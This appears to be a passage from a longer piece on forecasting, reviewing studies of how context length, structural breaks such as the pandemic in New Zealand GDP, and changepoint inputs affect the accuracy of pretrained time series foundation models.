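In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (September 2026), Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas varied the context for six pretrained models. Some of their results follow as symmetric percentage errors, which divide each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

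| Data and forecast horizon | Method | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish electricity demand, 24 hours | Chronos-2 | 6.7% (120 hours) | 4.4% (624 hours) |
| Road traffic, 60 seconds | TimesFM | 36% (180 seconds) | 22.5% (2,460 seconds) |
| US share prices, 5 days | TiRex | 1.40% (25 days) | 1.26% (509 days) |
| US share prices, 5 days | Average of the context | 2.50% (25 days) | 14.83% (509 days) |

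More context helped a lot for electricity demand, which has strong daily and weekly cycles. For traffic, TimesFM did best with 1,260 seconds, at 21%, and slightly worse with more. For share prices, more context made TiRex slightly better, but the plain average weighs a price from two years ago as heavily as yesterday's, so it falls far behind in a rising market. Michael and colleagues planted no breaks, so these results show only that a long context is usually safe when the pattern continues.

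A long history can also harm a forecast for reasons unrelated to breaks. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that accuracy improved as the context grew to 480 time steps, but TimesFM's error was very high at 1,920. That version of TimesFM had been trained on contexts of at most 512 steps. In Sprangers and colleagues' hourly tests, NHITS used only the last 48 values, yet its error rose from 2.4 to 5.4 times that of seasonal naive as the history grew. They had scaled the inputs by the mean and spread of the whole history, and the increase disappeared when they scaled each 48-hour window separately. A forecaster should check for such causes before blaming an old break for poor results.

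Pretraining could be most useful just after a break, when the new regime has little data. Sprangers and colleagues pretrained NHITS on simulated series and tested it on real ones. With histories of 16 to 36 observations, the pretrained network had 26% to 34% lower error than the same network trained only on the series to be forecast. But AutoETS was more accurate than both, and the network is about 700 times smaller than Chronos-2, so the result may not hold for large models. The short histories were also the latest parts of established series, not the first observations after a break.

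### Real breaks in New Zealand

The closest test of large pretrained models uses real breaks. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) forecast year-on-year growth in New Zealand's GDP and three of its sectors, one quarter ahead, from 1999 to 2024. They tested Chronos (from Amazon), Moirai (from Salesforce) and TimeGPT (from Nixtla, where Sprangers and colleagues work). The mean absolute errors for the services sector, in percentage points, are as follows.

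| Method | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last value | 0.33 | 5.11 | 0.89 |
| ARIMA | 0.27 | 5.00 | 1.24 |
| TimeGPT | 0.38 | about 4.4 | 2.16 |
| Chronos (small) | 0.31 | about 3.6 | 0.87 |
| Moirai (base) | 0.11 | 1.65 | 0.65 |

All five methods did far worse during the pandemic. Moirai's error was about a third of that from repeating the last value, but it had the same advantage in the calm years before, so the test is no evidence that Moirai handles breaks especially well. No pretrained model was significantly better than repeating the last value in any of the four series in 2020–2022, a period of only 12 quarters. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have trained on these series.

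The models differ more clearly after the shock. TimeGPT's error in that period was 2.4 times that of repeating the last value. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues describe forecasts that overshoot once a shock subsides and return to normal only gradually, with uncertainty ranges that stay too wide. They suggest using recent errors to correct the forecasts, much as exponential smoothing does.

Year-on-year growth makes this test harder to interpret. If output falls by 10% in one quarter and recovers in the next, growth is −10% in that quarter and about +11% a year later. The second jump is predictable from the way growth is calculated.

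### Following a break or ignoring it

A pretrained model that follows new values quickly will also follow faulty ones. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on histories with simulated faults, such as a sensor failure that spreads to other measurements. The pretrained models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile on faulty data. The model with the second-lowest error on clean data was the worst on faulty data.

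The faults in these tests change only the history, not the future, so a model should ignore them. A model could therefore do well on *TS-Fault* because it adapts slowly, which would be a weakness after a lasting change of level. A fair assessment also needs tests with lasting breaks, which a model should follow.

*Position* (2026), a critique of universal forecasting models, proposes measuring time to recovery, the number of observations after a break until a model's error returns to its earlier average. By this measure, seasonal naive would need 12 months to recover from a level shift. The measure should use errors averaged over many series, since one lucky forecast in a single noisy series could look like a recovery.

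### Giving the model the break

A forecaster who knows the date of a break can give it to the model as an extra input. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated sequences of 30 observations in which the relationship between two quantities changes once (*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*). Some transformers received the exact date of the change, some received only the interval in which it fell, and some received neither.

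Networks that were given the date of the change in advance were about as accurate as a regression fitted only to data from the current regime. Networks that had only the interval in which it would fall came close to a Bayesian average over all possible dates, the approach that BEAST takes. They recovered more slowly than the networks with the date, and they were less accurate before the change because their forecasts had to allow for one at any moment. They still had an advantage over real forecasters, because in training the change always came between observations 10 and 20 and they could learn its likely timing.

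Old data were sometimes worth keeping. In one experiment, the new relationship was roughly the reverse of the old one, and a network given the date of the break learned to use the earlier observations. Dudley and colleagues also report that adding changepoint information to an existing pretrained model, without retraining it, improved forecasts of infectious diseases and of market volatility around the US central bank's interest-rate announcements. The central bank publishes the dates of those announcements in advance, so the forecaster doesn't have to detect anything.

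Some pretrained models accept such information as an ordinary input. *Chronos-2* (2026), the paper on the Amazon model in the electricity test, gives the example of shop sales with a column that records whether the shop is open. Sales alone don't show whether a closure will continue, but the column does. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, trained their model partly on simulated series in which another variable causes a level shift or a closure. In their tests, inputs whose future values are known raised the model's skill score by 6.3 percentage points across 30 tasks. That gain includes inputs such as weather and promotions, so it doesn't isolate the value of knowing about a break.

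### A date to check, or a model that adjusts

An analyst can compare the date of an explicit changepoint with known events. For example, they can keep a Silverkite break that falls in the week the bakery lost its supermarket customer and delete one that falls on a public holiday. Adaptive methods don't allow this check. Chen and Wang caution that attention weights are not statistical tests, though they may look like a record of which dates are relevant to the forecast.

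Adaptive methods need no detection threshold, so they start to correct the forecast from the first observation after a break, when there is often too little evidence to detect it. They also never discard good data because of a false break. In the simulations and calculations above, exponential smoothing did better than waiting for a significant test when the break was a level shift and the forecast covered the next few periods.

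Estimating the date of a break is more useful when the slope has changed and the forecast horizon is long, because the flexibility that lets a smoothing method adapt also keeps adding error to its forecasts. Chen and Wang suggest combining pretrained models with changepoint detection. A forecaster can try this with little effort by running the same model twice, once on the full context and once on a context that starts at the suspected break. If the two forecasts agree, the break hardly matters for that model. If they differ, the difference shows how much the forecast depends on the date, and the forecaster can look for outside evidence before choosing between them.
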